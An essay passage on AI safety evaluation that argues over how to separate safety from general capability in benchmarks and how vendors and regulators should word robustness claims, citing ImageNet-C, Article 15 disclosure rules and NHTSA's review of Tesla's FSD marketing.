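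They also concede that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. This greatly weakens their objection. A high correlation shows that MT-Bench does not isolate a model's goals, but goals and competence could still be different things. Their own results suggest that they are, since moral knowledge and moral behaviour moved in opposite directions as capability rose.

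Researchers need some idea of what they are looking for before they can build a test, and they can get it from verbal distinctions. With the cleaning robot, they could keep the lighting and the task the same, scatter valuables among the litter, and count how many the robot throws away. They could then measure whether the result merely follows the robot's general competence. For image classifiers, better corruption tests would not answer this question, even if researchers carefully controlled for accuracy.

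### Advertising a robustness score

Ren and colleagues' rule is that developers should claim improved safety only for differential progress. Under this rule, a developer who builds a larger and more accurate classifier could not present its higher ImageNet-A score as a safety advance. A developer who creates a new AugMix-style training method could claim a safety advance for improved corruption robustness, provided they also published the change in ordinary accuracy.

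The rule makes sense for claims about research progress but is too strict for claims about products. If a new version of a car's vision system misses half as many pedestrians in fog, buyers and regulators have good reason to want to know, even if the whole improvement comes from a more capable model. Article 15 will require suppliers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. This information is useful because it describes how the product performs, whatever the cause.

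Claims about how well a car drives in bad weather can also be dangerous. In its investigation, NHTSA listed 15 marketing statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they implied more automation than the system provides. One was that FSD can drive in a blizzard. A driver who believes this may watch the road less closely when the cameras are most likely to fail.

Yu and colleagues recommend more modest wording for safety scores in general. They prefer "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" to "probability", because a failure rate on a fixed set of tests is not the chance of harm when a model is used. They also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

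A vendor making a modest claim based on ImageNet-C would report the error for each corruption separately, alongside the error on clean images and the errors of the product's previous version. The vendor would also disclose any training on those corruptions. A customer with a camera on a foggy coast could then look up the error for fog, which can't be recovered from a single mean corruption error (mCE).
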